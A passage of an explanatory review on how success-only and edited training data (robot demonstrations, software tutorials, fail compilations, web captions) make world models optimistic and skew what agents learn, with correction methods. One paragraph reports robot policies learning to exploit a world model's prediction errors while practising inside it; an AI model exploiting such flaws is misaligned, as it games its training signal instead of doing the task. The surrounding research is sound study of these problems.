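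The experiment shows that a faulty reward can redirect a robot, but not that success-only data caused the fault, because both reward models had trained on failures. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data lacked the right kind of failure, and recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the requested action on the wrong object. Lee and colleagues may have made such examples rarer. They had a language model write instructions for partly successful attempts, but required it to keep the same target object, so it could not, for example, replace "cabinet" with "upper cabinet door".

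## Robot world models that predict success

Some robots use a world model to predict what each possible action will do, then take the action with the best predicted result, much as the driving systems chose between paths. If the model learned only from successful demonstrations, it may predict success for bad actions too. The robot can then choose a bad action even though it is trying to do exactly what people asked.

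Suppose a robot considers ten ways to grip a cup, nine of which would drop it. If its world model gives all ten the same chance of success, the robot will pick the good grip about one time in ten. If the model instead overestimates every grip's chances by the same amount, the robot will still pick the good grip, though it might attempt lifts it should refuse.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a robot model that can plan in this way. It predicts the camera images that would follow each action, then gives each predicted future a value that is higher when success is more likely or closer. The researchers found that demonstrations alone were not enough for planning, because they covered only successful outcomes. In one case, the model failed to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. The researchers then trained the model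 further on 648 recordings of robots' own attempts, after which planning raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points. This gain is relative to acting without planning, so it doesn't show how much harm planning with the original model would have done.

Robots can also practise inside a world model, where they may learn to exploit its mistakes. The model in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) sometimes predicted success for noisy actions that failed. Adding 8,000 failed attempts at a pushing task to its training data reduced this error, and the success rate of a robot policy that practised inside it rose from 20.5% to 22.5%. Adding the same failures to the behaviour cloning data lowered success from 15.1% to 13.6%. The differences are small, but they match the earlier calculation about game clips, in which failures helped a model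 that predicts outcomes and harmed one that copies actions.

### Why one action per situation is not enough

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that a model can fit its training data perfectly well without learning what other actions would have done. Let f(x, a) be a model's prediction of success for action a in situation x. Suppose the recordings show only one action in each situation, π(x). Then define another predictor:

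h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The predictor h ignores the action it is given, but it gives the same answer as f for every recorded example, so no number of such recordings can favour f over h. If people always grip the cup firmly, for instance, h will predict the same outcome for a loose grip as for a firm one. If every recording also ends in success, a model can fit the data by always predicting success.

Training favours a model that takes the action into account once the data include a second recording from the same situation, in which a loose grip drops the cup. A predictor that ignores the action must give both grips the same chance of success. Its best choice is 50%, which gives a total logarithmic loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for the two recordings. A predictor that gives the firm grip an 88% chance and the loose grip a 12% chance has a total loss of 0.26.

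The proof shows what the data allow, but a real network may learn something different. For example, it might infer from related situations that loose grips fail.

### How MiraBench measures optimism

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of robot world models and general video generators. They kept the starting image the same but altered the commands for a successful task in one of six ways: weakening the grip, releasing the object early, opening the hand before the arm arrived, shaking the arms during contact, tilting the wrists, or overshooting the object. Models that take text received a description of the fault, such as picking up an apple with only 0.1 newton of force.

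Optimism here is the share of failing actions for which the model's video shows success. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues had each model generate one video from the original commands and another from the altered ones. A vision-language model then compared seven frames near the end of each video. If the object was in roughly the same place or state in at least four frames, the prediction counted as optimistic. This method agreed with human judgements in 87.8% of clear cases. But it tests whether the altered commands changed the outcome, so two videos that both show failure can also count as optimistic.

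Optimism ranged from 12.8% for Wan 2.1, a general video generator, to 87.2% for the larger version of DreamDojo, a robot world model. Further training on successful demonstrations raised the smaller DreamDojo's optimism from 51.3% to 76.9% and the share of normal tasks completed in its videos from 14% to 92%. The larger version improved almost as much at normal tasks, but its optimism stayed at 87.2%.

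The smaller model's increase fits the idea that success-only data causes optimism, but the model had rarely shown a completed task before this training, so it had few successes to repeat. Wan 2.1's low score is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In one example, its video showed the robot failing even with the normal instruction, so there was no success for it to repeat wrongly.

Yang and colleagues also assume that every alteration makes the task fail. When Xu and colleagues ran similar alterations in a simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. They used a different robot, different tasks and some weaker alterations. Still, their result suggests that some predictions MiraBench counts as optimistic could be correct.

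In another example, the instruction described a humanoid robot trying to lift a milk carton and failing. Wan 2.2, a later version of the video generator, instead generated a realistic video of the robot lifting the carton cleanly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward predicting success that overrode the instruction. The model may also have misinterpreted the instruction, which mentioned the failure only at the end. Robot data containing only successes can't be the cause here, because Wan 2.2 wasn't trained on robot manipulation.

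### Altering demonstrations and checking the outcome

Xu and colleagues tried to correct existing models with a method called CureWM. They start with a successful demonstration and choose a moment during the approach, grasp, carry or placement. From that moment on, they alter the actions in one of MiraBench's six ways, at several strengths. They then execute the altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot and record whether it succeeds. They fine-tune the model on these failures and successes together with its original data, without changing its design or training objective.

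The main test used LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks in four groups. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Cosmos Policy on the official LIBERO data and another on the same data plus 242 failures and 580 successes made by altering LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. They counted a value above 0.5 for a failing action as optimistic, and a value of 0.5 or below for a successful action as a false alarm. They also reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

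Each cell shows the result with official data only, then the result with CureWM:

| Task group | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms on successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

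On LIBERO-Goal, CureWM made the model's warnings more useful despite the extra false alarms. The test contained 484 failures and 1,196 successes, so random warnings would be correct 29% of the time. About 21% of the warnings from the model trained on official data were correct, compared with about 43% from the CureWM model. The 30.2% optimism figure comes from the best of four training runs; the average across all four was 37.9%.

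The improvement also depended on the type of mistake. For weak grips, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86, but for shaking arms it stayed near chance. For tilted wrists, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false alarm rate on successful attempts also rose, from 35% to 68%. The model seems to have partly learned that tilted wrists lead to failure, even though most attempts with tilted wrists succeeded.

The official data included 300 failures among its 2,000 recordings, so a complete absence of failures can't explain the original model's optimism. Training more often on those 300 reduced the optimism only to 78.3%.

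### Why pessimism is not discrimination

On LIBERO-10, which consists of longer tasks, both copies of the model predicted failure for more than 99% of the successes, so their low optimism of 2.5% doesn't show that they could tell failures from successes. Their AUROC was close to chance, and these values would be almost useless to a planner choosing between actions.

The threshold may explain some of the false alarms. Training reduces the value of a future success by 1% for each remaining step, so even a guaranteed success has a value below 0.5 when it is more than about 69 steps away. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it couldn't make the model rank successes above failures.

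Xu and colleagues also deliberately trained a pessimistic model by labelling every altered attempt a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. Its optimism on the training failures was 10.3%, compared with 16.9% for CureWM, so it would look like the better model by that measure alone. But it was worse at distinguishing successes from failures. It gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, and on new attempts the average difference in value between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

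### Results on a real robot

For a test on a real robot arm, the researchers used Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video. They trained one copy on 31 recordings of the arm successfully moving a cup, and another on the same recordings plus 90 failures and 24 successes from altered attempts. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure, as measured by a network that compares images.

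Across two evaluations with 15 failing actions each, optimistic predictions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Adding only the 24 altered successes to the ordinary training data left all 15 predictions optimistic in the first evaluation, so those successes alone can't explain the improvement. However, the CureWM copy had far more distinct recordings to learn from. Correcting the model on cups also didn't help it predict cube picking.

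Three people who didn't know which model had made each video also judged predictions from the first evaluation. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 failing actions appeared to succeed in videos from the model before correction, and none did after correction with CureWM. The image comparison had counted 13 before correction and 6 after. The human judgments confirmed the improvement, but they also showed that the automatic measure had overstated how often both models wrongly predicted success.

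### Altered failures and ordinary failures

Collecting a robot's own failures would be simpler than altering demonstrations. Xu and colleagues ran the released Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Goal 8,000 times and obtained 238 failures. They compared 140 of these with 140 failures from altered demonstrations, keeping the number of failures per task, the successful recordings and the length of training the same for both sets.

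The robot's own failures reduced optimism from 79.3% to 66.9%, but mostly by lowering the values of good and bad actions alike. The average difference in value between successes and failures was only 0.014. With the altered demonstrations, optimism fell to 46.9% and the difference was 0.124.

This supports showing a model different actions from the same situation, as the proof suggests. However, the test also used altered demonstrations, which gave training on altered demonstrations an advantage. The two training sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures, so the shared starting situations may not explain the whole gap.

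### Predicting that nothing moves

World models can mispredict failures without predicting success. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) finds that existing models consistently predict failed attempts less accurately than successful ones. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated clips, about half of which involved failures. The best model's error in predicting where objects moved was only 10.4% lower than the error from simply repeating the first frame, and two models did worse than this baseline. The models' videos often left an object near its starting place even when the robot had pushed or turned it. Such a prediction is pessimistic if the task is to lift a bottle, but optimistic if the task is to reach past the bottle without knocking it over.

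The same study isolates the effect of success-only data better than MiraBench does. The researchers trained copies of one model on different mixtures of recordings. Replacing half of the successful grasps with failed contacts, in which the gripper closed without securing the object, reduced the error on such contacts from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels. The error on successful grasps rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.3. Leaving out failures therefore made the model worse at predicting them, although the experiment measured movement and didn't test what a robot would choose.

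### A false belief that looks like a wrong goal

The robots' goal in these experiments was to complete the task, and the researchers changed only the predictions. Success-only data can therefore give a robot false beliefs without changing its goal, as it probably did in the driving models that failed to predict collisions. An observer who sees only the robot's choices could easily mistake its false beliefs for a different goal.

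Suppose a robot values delivering a cup at 1 and the time saved by a quick grip at 0.05. The quick grip delivers the cup 40% of the time and a careful grip 95% of the time, but the robot's model predicts 95% for both. The robot chooses the quick grip because it appears to save time without making delivery less likely. An observer who assumes that the robot knows the real odds will conclude that it values delivery at no more than 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. That is less than a tenth of the true value, so the robot will seem to care little whether it drops the cup.

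As with the agent that bounced off enemies, the robot's goal is suspect only if it predicted the failure and went ahead anyway. If its model predicted a successful delivery, researchers can correct the prediction and see whether the robot's choice changes.

Xu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about that last step. Without a planner, robots using the CureWM model completed 96.6% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.8% for the model trained on official data. In another simulator, RoboCasa, using the corrected values to choose between actions brought no clear benefit, and training on altered grasps reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. This was probably partly because the same network also chooses the robot's actions and had learned to copy some of the failed ones. When the researchers stopped it from copying them, success rose to 20 of 30.

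A model's predictions can also contradict each other. For failures caused by tilted wrists, CureWM reduced optimism in Cosmos Policy's values from 93.9% to 24.5%, but in its predicted images only from 100% to 81.6%. The images often showed success for an action whose value indicated failure. If a planner rejected such an action because of its low value, someone who saw only the images might think the robot didn't want to complete the task.

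## Instructional videos and fail compilations

Tutorials mostly show a job going right, like the demonstrations that made some robots' world models optimistic. Tutorial makers tend to cut mistakes, waiting, checking and recovery, so an agent could learn from tutorials that nobody needs to check a result. Fail compilations show only jobs going wrong, such as people falling off ladders, and an agent could infer from them that falling is the goal of climbing a ladder.

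### What tutorial makers cut

In *My toxic trait is thinking I'll remember this*, Drosos, Sarkar and Gordon (2024) classified 360 viewer comments on 90 Excel tutorial videos from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, then interviewed eight creators, who had more than 790,000 followers on average.

The creators had practical reasons for their cuts. One removes slow calculations because "no one wants to sit there and watch Power Query load". Another, after making a mistake, restores the spreadsheet and carries on, so that viewers see no interruption. A third leaves out alternative keyboard shortcuts because the platform's algorithm won't promote a video that is too long. The cuts sometimes confuse viewers. In one video, the creator fixed an error but edited out the repair, and a viewer who noticed the error expected to be shown how to fix it.

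Of the 360 comments, 26 concerned missing steps. Another 65 came from people whose spreadsheet behaved differently from the one in the video, and 78 from people trying to adapt the lesson to their own data. One viewer asked, "how do we know it's accurate?" These figures don't show how often tutorials cause problems, because the researchers chose videos with at least four comments about problems. Not all of the problems came from editing, since 61 comments concerned differences between versions of Excel.

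A person who gets stuck can ask in the comments, but an agent trained on the video has only the footage the creator kept. If the creator cut the 40 seconds between starting a query and seeing the result, the agent may learn to click on the result immediately after starting the query.

Leaving recoveries out of videos could do more harm. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps and the task has 39 steps. If it can't recover from mistakes, it will finish 45% of the time. If it can recover from nine mistakes in ten, it will finish 92% of the time. Recovery would take up very little of even an unedited recording, so a small cut can remove most of the evidence of a valuable skill.

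Cuts can also affect the goals a learner infers. Suppose creators keep only one check in a hundred but keep all the other steps. If editing works like selection of individual steps, the apparent reward for checking is 4.6 units too low under the earlier formula (with β set to 1). The learner would conclude that people hardly care whether their totals are right.

### Narration that doesn't match the action

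Researchers collected tutorials on a large scale before anyone used them to train computer-use agents. In 2019 Miech, Zhukov and colleagues built HowTo100M, a dataset of 136 million clips from 1.22 million narrated videos. They took about 23,000 physical tasks from the advice site WikiHow, searched YouTube for each one, and used the subtitles as descriptions of what was on screen. They therefore didn't have to pay anyone to write captions, but search rankings and the speakers' habits determined what the data contained.

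The subtitles often didn't describe what was on screen. A cook may describe the sauce while chopping an onion, or talk about their grandmother while stirring. When the researchers checked 400 clips by hand, only about half showed any object or action the speaker mentioned. In a stricter check of a sample, Han, Xie and Zisserman (*Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, 2022) found that about 30% of sentences matched something visible in the video, and only about 15% did so at the moment they were spoken.

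Later methods tolerate some of this mismatch between narration and video. A 2020 method by Miech and colleagues compares each clip with several neighbouring sentences and gives the best matches the most weight. This helps when a cook mentions the onion ten seconds late, but not when the cook never mentions turning the heat down.

### Learning to use computers from tutorials

Computer-use agents look at screenshots and produce clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Their developers have to infer people's actions from the screen, as OpenAI did with Minecraft, and most have adopted a solution similar to OpenAI's.

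In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) began with searches such as "Excel tutorial" and added whole YouTube channels when at least 80% of a sample met their standards. They kept stretches of at least six seconds in which a mouse cursor was visible in most frames. One network then found each action, and another worked out details such as where the person had clicked. They obtained 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

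A language model also wrote a short statement of the intention behind each step, based on the screen before and after it and about a minute of narration on either side. This gives the agent more to learn from than the click alone. However, if a presenter opened the wrong menu and left the mistake in the video, the model might well generate a made-up reason for opening it, much as hindsight relabelling treats an accidental outcome as a goal.

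Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, collected 53,125 tutorials for 69 applications. To label them, they trained a network to predict a single action from two consecutive screens, using about 600,000 steps taken by an automated web browser. They discarded footage of people talking to the camera and segments that were zoomed, cropped or blurred. Discarding zoomed segments may remove some of the most important moments, since the creators of the Excel videos zoom in on whatever they want viewers to notice.

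Labelling errors can make an agent worse after training on tutorials than it was before. When Song and colleagues trained an existing agent on videos labelled with an older method, its success rate on a set of Windows tasks fell from 18.1% to 12.9%. When they used their own labels for the same videos, the rate rose from 18.1% to 24.0%. A bad habit in an agent trained on tutorials may therefore come from the labels rather than from anything the presenter did or cut from the video.

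Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these collections in *Video2GUI*. They used a classifier to select about 20 million YouTube videos from 500 million, based on titles and descriptions. Another model scored the first minute of each selected video for relevance, clarity of instruction and recording quality, and they kept 4.16 million. Selecting for clear instruction is sensible, but it probably also favours presenters who rehearse and edit.

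In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) used only 16,974 videos but took more care to avoid misleading clues. They rejected videos with many coloured boxes or arrows, because an agent might learn to click on the arrow. For the same reason, they looked for an earlier frame in which the cursor wasn't yet on the target.

All four teams trained fairly small models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all reported improvements:

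| Study | Test | Without the tutorial data | With it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lu and colleagues | Desktop tasks completed (OSWorld-Verified) | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Desktop tasks completed (OSWorld-Verified) | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Phone tasks completed (AndroidWorld) | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | Score for choosing individual steps (AgentNetBench) | 63.6% | 65.2% |

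The rows aren't comparable because the teams started with different models and two of them also trained on other data. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the model trained on tutorials completed only 6.0% of the phone tasks until it was also trained on cleaner, curated data. The tutorials, like the online Minecraft videos, seem to have given models abilities that further training made usable.

Some developers now use screen recordings at a far larger scale. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection, again with actions labelled by a network. Recordings that nobody edited for an audience would contain more waiting and fumbling than tutorials do.

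### Waiting, undoing and stopping to ask

None of these studies counts how often its agent checked a result, undid a mistake or stopped to ask the user a question. Xie and colleagues come closest, because they report results for separate kinds of action.

Waiting was the right action on 567 steps of a phone test. The model chose it 23.6% of the time before training on tutorials and 20.5% afterwards, a difference of 18 steps that could be due to chance. The researchers had cut idle stretches from the videos, but waits still made up 3.7% of the actions they extracted. Their explanation is that it is hard to tell from a single screenshot whether something is still loading.

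Another test included 54 requests to find something that wasn't on the screen. The original model correctly rejected three of them, and the trained model rejected none. Tutorials may not have caused this failure, since the pipeline had produced examples of missing targets but the researchers left them out of the training mixture.

The model's score for recognising when a task was finished rose from zero to 21.7%. This is weak evidence that tutorials teach agents when to stop, because the researchers had added an artificial final step to every sequence.

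Undoing is especially hard to study with this kind of data. People often undo with a keyboard shortcut, which leaves little trace on the screen, and Lu and colleagues' detector found only 8% of key presses in its test recordings, compared with 76% of clicks. Even if a presenter left a mistake and its undo in the video, the agent might never receive the undo as an example.

Lu and colleagues argue that their agent learned to correct errors. When they raised the step limit from 20 to 50, its success rate rose from 14.1% to 15.8%, while an agent without the video training stayed at 9.3%. The gain is about six tasks out of 369. The agent may have used the extra steps to correct mistakes, or just to finish a few long tasks.

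Written tutorials may also omit steps or assume that the reader has already set something up, as Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *TutorialGUI*. They extracted procedures from the official guides to six scientific programs and gave them to GPT-5.5 as reference material. The model completed an average of 19.9% of tasks without tutorial material and 25.9% with the extracted procedures, but the procedures made it do worse in three of the six programs.

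The researchers then had an agent carry out each procedure in the real program, fill in missing steps and discard procedures that didn't work. Success rose to 29.9%. Letting the agent explore related operations the guides hadn't covered raised it to 48.2%, so the guides' narrow coverage seems to have been a bigger problem than their missing steps. The researchers did this checking while building the library of procedures, and the study doesn't measure whether GPT-5.5 became more inclined to check its own work.

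The agent's failure to check its work looks like a gap in habits or skill, and there is no evidence here that it prefers unchecked work. To isolate the effect of editing, researchers could train one agent on the creators' raw recordings and another on the published versions, then see which one notices a wrong total.

### What people don't say about pictures

People also tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious or unimportant to mention when they write the text that accompanies images, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that this bias explains several weaknesses in vision-language models.

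The researchers focus on four kinds of information: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or will happen next. Someone posting a picture of a crowd is likely to write "at the game today!" and unlikely to write that it shows 37 people. Someone captioning a photo of a cat and a dog has no reason to mention that there are no parrots. The researchers searched large collections of captions for words such as "left of" and "before", then checked samples by hand to estimate how many captions actually conveyed the information.

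They also asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Some received the instructions from COCO, an older captioning project, and others received new instructions that asked for all four kinds of information:

| Information | Captions in LAION, scraped from the web | COCO's instructions | New instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position | 0.1% | 8% | 14% |
| Number | 1.7% | 23% | 39% |
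| Absence | 0.1% | 2% | 52% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 2% | 44% |

People could evidently supply the information when asked, but they volunteered little beyond the request. When another project's instructions asked for numbers and positions, people gave plenty of both, but only one caption in 100 mentioned time. Requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention.

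Models trained on web captions had matching weaknesses. One test asked them to choose the one true statement out of four about what an object was not. Versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text, were right only 12% to 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They seem to have ignored the word "not" and picked a description that fitted the picture. OpenAI's o1, the best model on this test, scored 64.7%, while people scored 100%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

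Increasing the scale did not solve the problem for CLIP. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. Larger models and more data did not improve performance on position or time, and improved it very little on absence. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing if the trend continued. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either.

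A small experiment supports the idea that better-balanced data would help. The researchers further trained an existing model on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of examples with the usual share of counting raised the score only to 50.7%. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of questions, so the experiment didn't test captions written under the new instructions.

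These are recognition failures, and the captions described still pictures. The failures are still relevant to tutorials because checking often depends on noticing what is absent or hasn't happened yet, such as a file that hasn't saved. A presenter who says "now click Save" has little reason to add that no warning message has appeared.

### Fail compilations and the Oops! dataset

The best-known research collection of mishaps is Oops!, which Epstein, Chen and Vondrick introduced in 2020. It contains 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours of video, from fail compilations on YouTube. Like the crash footage that drivers upload, it can't show how often things go wrong, but the researchers built it to test whether a model can tell intended actions from unintended ones.

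Paid workers marked the moment in each clip when the action stopped going to plan. If a skateboarder jumped, landed badly and fell, for example, they would mark the bad landing. Models then had three tasks: classifying a short segment as intentional, unintentional or containing the change between them; finding the moment of change; and predicting from earlier footage that something was about to go wrong.

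The researchers compared a network trained on labelled human actions with others trained on unlabelled video. One of these learned by guessing whether a clip was playing at its normal speed, and it did nearly as well as the network trained with labels. People did considerably better than any of the models.

A later benchmark, *Black Swan* (2025), used the same kind of footage to test models that can discuss a video. Chinchure and colleagues hid part of each clip and asked what had happened, or showed more of the clip and asked whether an earlier explanation still held. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell as much as 32% short of human performance. These models are now old, like those in the caption study. They may also have scored poorly because they had trouble seeing fast movements, so the results don't establish that they expected ordinary endings.

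The mark in each Oops! clip helps with inferring goals by separating evidence of what the person wanted from evidence of what went wrong. The skateboarder's approach still suggests that the goal was to slide along the rail. In *Learning Goals from Failure* (2021), Epstein and Vondrick used this footage to train a model that predicts what people were trying to do. It matched or beat models trained on large labelled collections of successful actions. A model can therefore learn about goals from footage of mishaps if the mishaps are marked.

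### Learning from labelled failures

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) gives a way to use such labels. It builds on a standard method that describes behaviour by its average features, such as speed or time spent in water. The standard method looks for a reward that would make the agent's averages match those of successful demonstrations, while leaving its behaviour as random as possible in other respects.

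Their version takes a separate set of failed demonstrations and adds a second weight for each feature:

failure weight = (agent's average − failures' average) / λ

The smaller the number λ, the more the failures count. Suppose people are cycling along a narrow path beside a pond. The agent currently spends 1% of its time in the water, and the failed riders spent 40% of theirs there. With λ at 0.1, the failure weight for being in the water is (0.01 − 0.40)/0.1, or −3.9, so the agent learns to avoid it. If the failed riders went at the same speed as the agent, the failure weight for speed is zero, so the failures don't affect how the agent values speed.

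In simulation and on data from a real robot, this method learned faster than the standard one and performed better in new situations. The advantage was greatest when there were few successful demonstrations. A handful of good rides might not show whether people mind getting wet, because none of the riders went near the edge. The failures provide examples to compare them with. The researchers knew which demonstrations had failed, as laboratories with collections of failed robot attempts usually do.

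Without the labels, the same recordings have the opposite effect. A program that counts the falls as successful demonstrations will look for a reward that makes the agent spend 40% of its time in the pond, even though the riders' goal hasn't changed.

The earlier Bayesian method shows how reliable a label has to be. Suppose riders who want to reach the end of the path fall in 2% of the time, and people who want a swim go in 90% of the time. A naive learner that sees one clip of a rider going in will multiply the odds that the rider wanted a swim by 45. Now suppose the compilation's editor labels 95% of real accidents as accidents, but also 1% of deliberate plunges. The label multiplies the odds of an accident by 95, so a learner that starts with even odds and uses both the clip and the label will put the odds that the rider wanted to stay dry at about 2 to 1.

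That margin is thin, because the naive learner would again conclude that riders want to swim if the editor labelled more than about 2% of deliberate plunges as accidents. People do stage accidents for an audience, so that error rate is plausible. A learner that knew the channel publishes only plunges would be much harder to fool, because it would not treat the fall as evidence of intent and would give the label its full 95 to 1 weight in favour of an accident.

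## Correcting the skew

Designers who know how a channel selects its videos can give some of them more weight than others in training. They can also label recordings so that the learner has a description of what it is watching, or pay for recordings that nobody would otherwise upload.

### Counting rare uploads more heavily

Inverse-probability weighting counts each recording 1/s times, where s is the probability that such behaviour reaches the learner, so that the recording also represents similar behaviour that did not. In the speedrun example, people publish half of their fast runs and one in 200 of their ordinary ones, so a fast video gets a weight of 2 and an ordinary video a weight of 200. The seven fast videos then represent 14 runs and the three ordinary ones represent 600. The estimated share of fast runs falls from 70% to 2.3%, close to the true figure of 2%.

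A learner that compares a short list of goals doesn't need weights, because it can put s straight into Bayes' rule. Weights are more useful for behaviour cloning, where engineers can multiply each example's contribution to training. But the three ordinary videos would then supply 98% of the total weight, and the agent would copy those three players' quirks. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

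(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 614²/120,028, so the ten videos are worth about three. Another ten videos from the same players could easily give a different answer:

| Ordinary runs among the ten videos | Chance of this happening | Estimated share of fast runs after weighting | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 13% | 1.0% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 26% | 2.3% | 3.1 |
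| 1 | 9% | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2% | 100% | 10 |

If all ten videos are fast, they get equal weights, so weighting doesn't change the estimate. The effective sample size is then at its maximum, so it can't be used to detect the problem when the estimate is worst.

No weight can restore behaviour that nobody filmed, because the weight would be 1/0 and there would be no recording to apply it to. Behaviour that people rarely upload is almost as hard to correct for. If people published one stair climb in 100,000, a weight of 100,000 would be right on average. But out of 1,000 climbs, there would be a 99% chance that none was published, and if one was, it could outweigh everything else in the collection.

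The weights don't have to be exact, though. Only their ratio affects the estimated share, and with these ten videos any ratio above about 9 would lead the learner to infer that the goal is completion. The true ratio is 100, so a designer could underestimate it by a factor of 11 and still get the right answer. But errors multiply across the six stages at which behaviour drops out. Underestimating the skew by a factor of 1.5 at each stage would be just enough to make the learner infer speed again.

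To estimate the ratio, researchers need some recordings that nobody selected. Suppose they record 1,000 runs regardless of outcome, and 20 are fast. Comparing the odds of a fast run in this sample with the odds among the uploads would give a ratio of 100. Because the sample has only 20 fast runs, the 95% confidence interval would be wide, from about 64 to 156, but still precise enough.

This is much harder for online video in general. The people in the sample would have to play like the people who upload, and the researchers would have to know which features affect publication. Someone may upload a run because a friend laughed at it, which the video doesn't show. Recommendation systems also change, so weights go out of date. Even researchers who do their own filtering, such as the CROWD team, may not keep the necessary records.

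### Weights that favour action

Developers weight their training data, but not always towards ordinary behaviour. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a game-playing agent from ByteDance that learned partly from recordings in which more than 90% of actions repeated the one before. OpenAI's Minecraft team had dealt with a similar problem by deleting idle frames. ByteDance's researchers objected that players sometimes need to wait, so they kept the repeated actions but halved the weight of each successive repeat, which means a wait of any length counts for less than two actions at full weight.

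Giving repeated idle steps less weight is better than deleting them, but it still biases the agent towards moving, because the weight depends on what the player does next. Suppose a player hiding from a guard has a 1% chance of moving at each step. After five idle steps, a sixth idle step has a weight of 1/32, while a move has a weight of 1. A model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would put the chance of moving at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/32), or 24%. Later training might correct this bias.

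### Asking a model for ordinary behaviour

Perhaps large models don't need corrected data at all. To predict a wide range of videos well, a model has to distinguish a speedrunner's opening from a beginner's. It should therefore learn how each kind of person plays as well as how common each kind is:

P(action | situation) = sum over kinds of P(kind | situation) × P(action | situation, kind)

If selective publishing distorts only how common each kind of play is, a user can correct for this by naming the kind they want. Speedruns could make up 99% of the videos without affecting how the model plays when someone asks for a casual run. The user may not need a label, since Pantograph argues that a model can infer a player's skill and tendencies from the video.

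This argument is sound as long as the recordings of each kind are typical of that kind. If casual players upload only their luckiest sessions, a model asked for casual play will play as if such luck were normal.

The chess program Maia is an early success for this approach. In 2020 its developers trained nine versions, each on games between people at a different skill level, and each version was best at predicting the moves of players near the level it was trained on. But the games came from Lichess, which records every rated game, so the developers had plenty of ordinary play to train on.

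*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from good and poor demonstrations, failures, and the attempts of earlier models. Each recording was labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the segments in which the robot made a mistake. People supplied the scores and marked the mistakes.

To test the labels, the researchers took recordings of people operating robots to fold laundry and sorted them by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, once with labels and once without. The models with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while those without labels could get worse. A model without labels has to blend careful and clumsy folding, but labels let it learn from the clumsy folding without copying it.

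This is good evidence that labels can separate kinds of behaviour, but Ai and colleagues used them only to request the best behaviour. When running the robot, they always request a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recordings for that task match or beat. That is closer to a highlight than to ordinary competent behaviour. They could test whether the labels can also be used to get ordinary behaviour by requesting a quality of 3 and a typical speed, then comparing the robot with a typical human operator.

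Asking more forcefully could also produce a caricature. For some difficult tasks, the researchers strengthen the labels with classifier-free guidance, which pushes the model away from what it would do without them. It roughly multiplies each action's probability by this factor:

(probability with the label / probability without it)^β

They use values of β from 1.3 to 2.2. Suppose players wait for a guard in 80% of ordinary sessions but in only 10% of all recordings. With β at 1.3, a model asked for ordinary play would wait more than 99% of the time.

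### When the label is missing, ignored or wrong

If nobody specifies a kind of behaviour, the model reproduces the proportions in its training data, so the skew returns. Ai and colleagues hid the quality labels on 15% of training examples so that the model could also work without them. But they always supplied labels when they ran that model, and their comparison without labels used a separately trained one. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the first model does when no label is given.

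A model may also fail to follow its instructions. After its first stage of training, ByteDance's agent sometimes pressed the space bar to jump when its instructions gave a different key. It also tended to press common keys, such as the one for walking forward, regardless of what was on screen. The researchers then randomly changed the keys in the training data and stated the new ones in the instructions, so that the agent could no longer rely on the keys it had learned.

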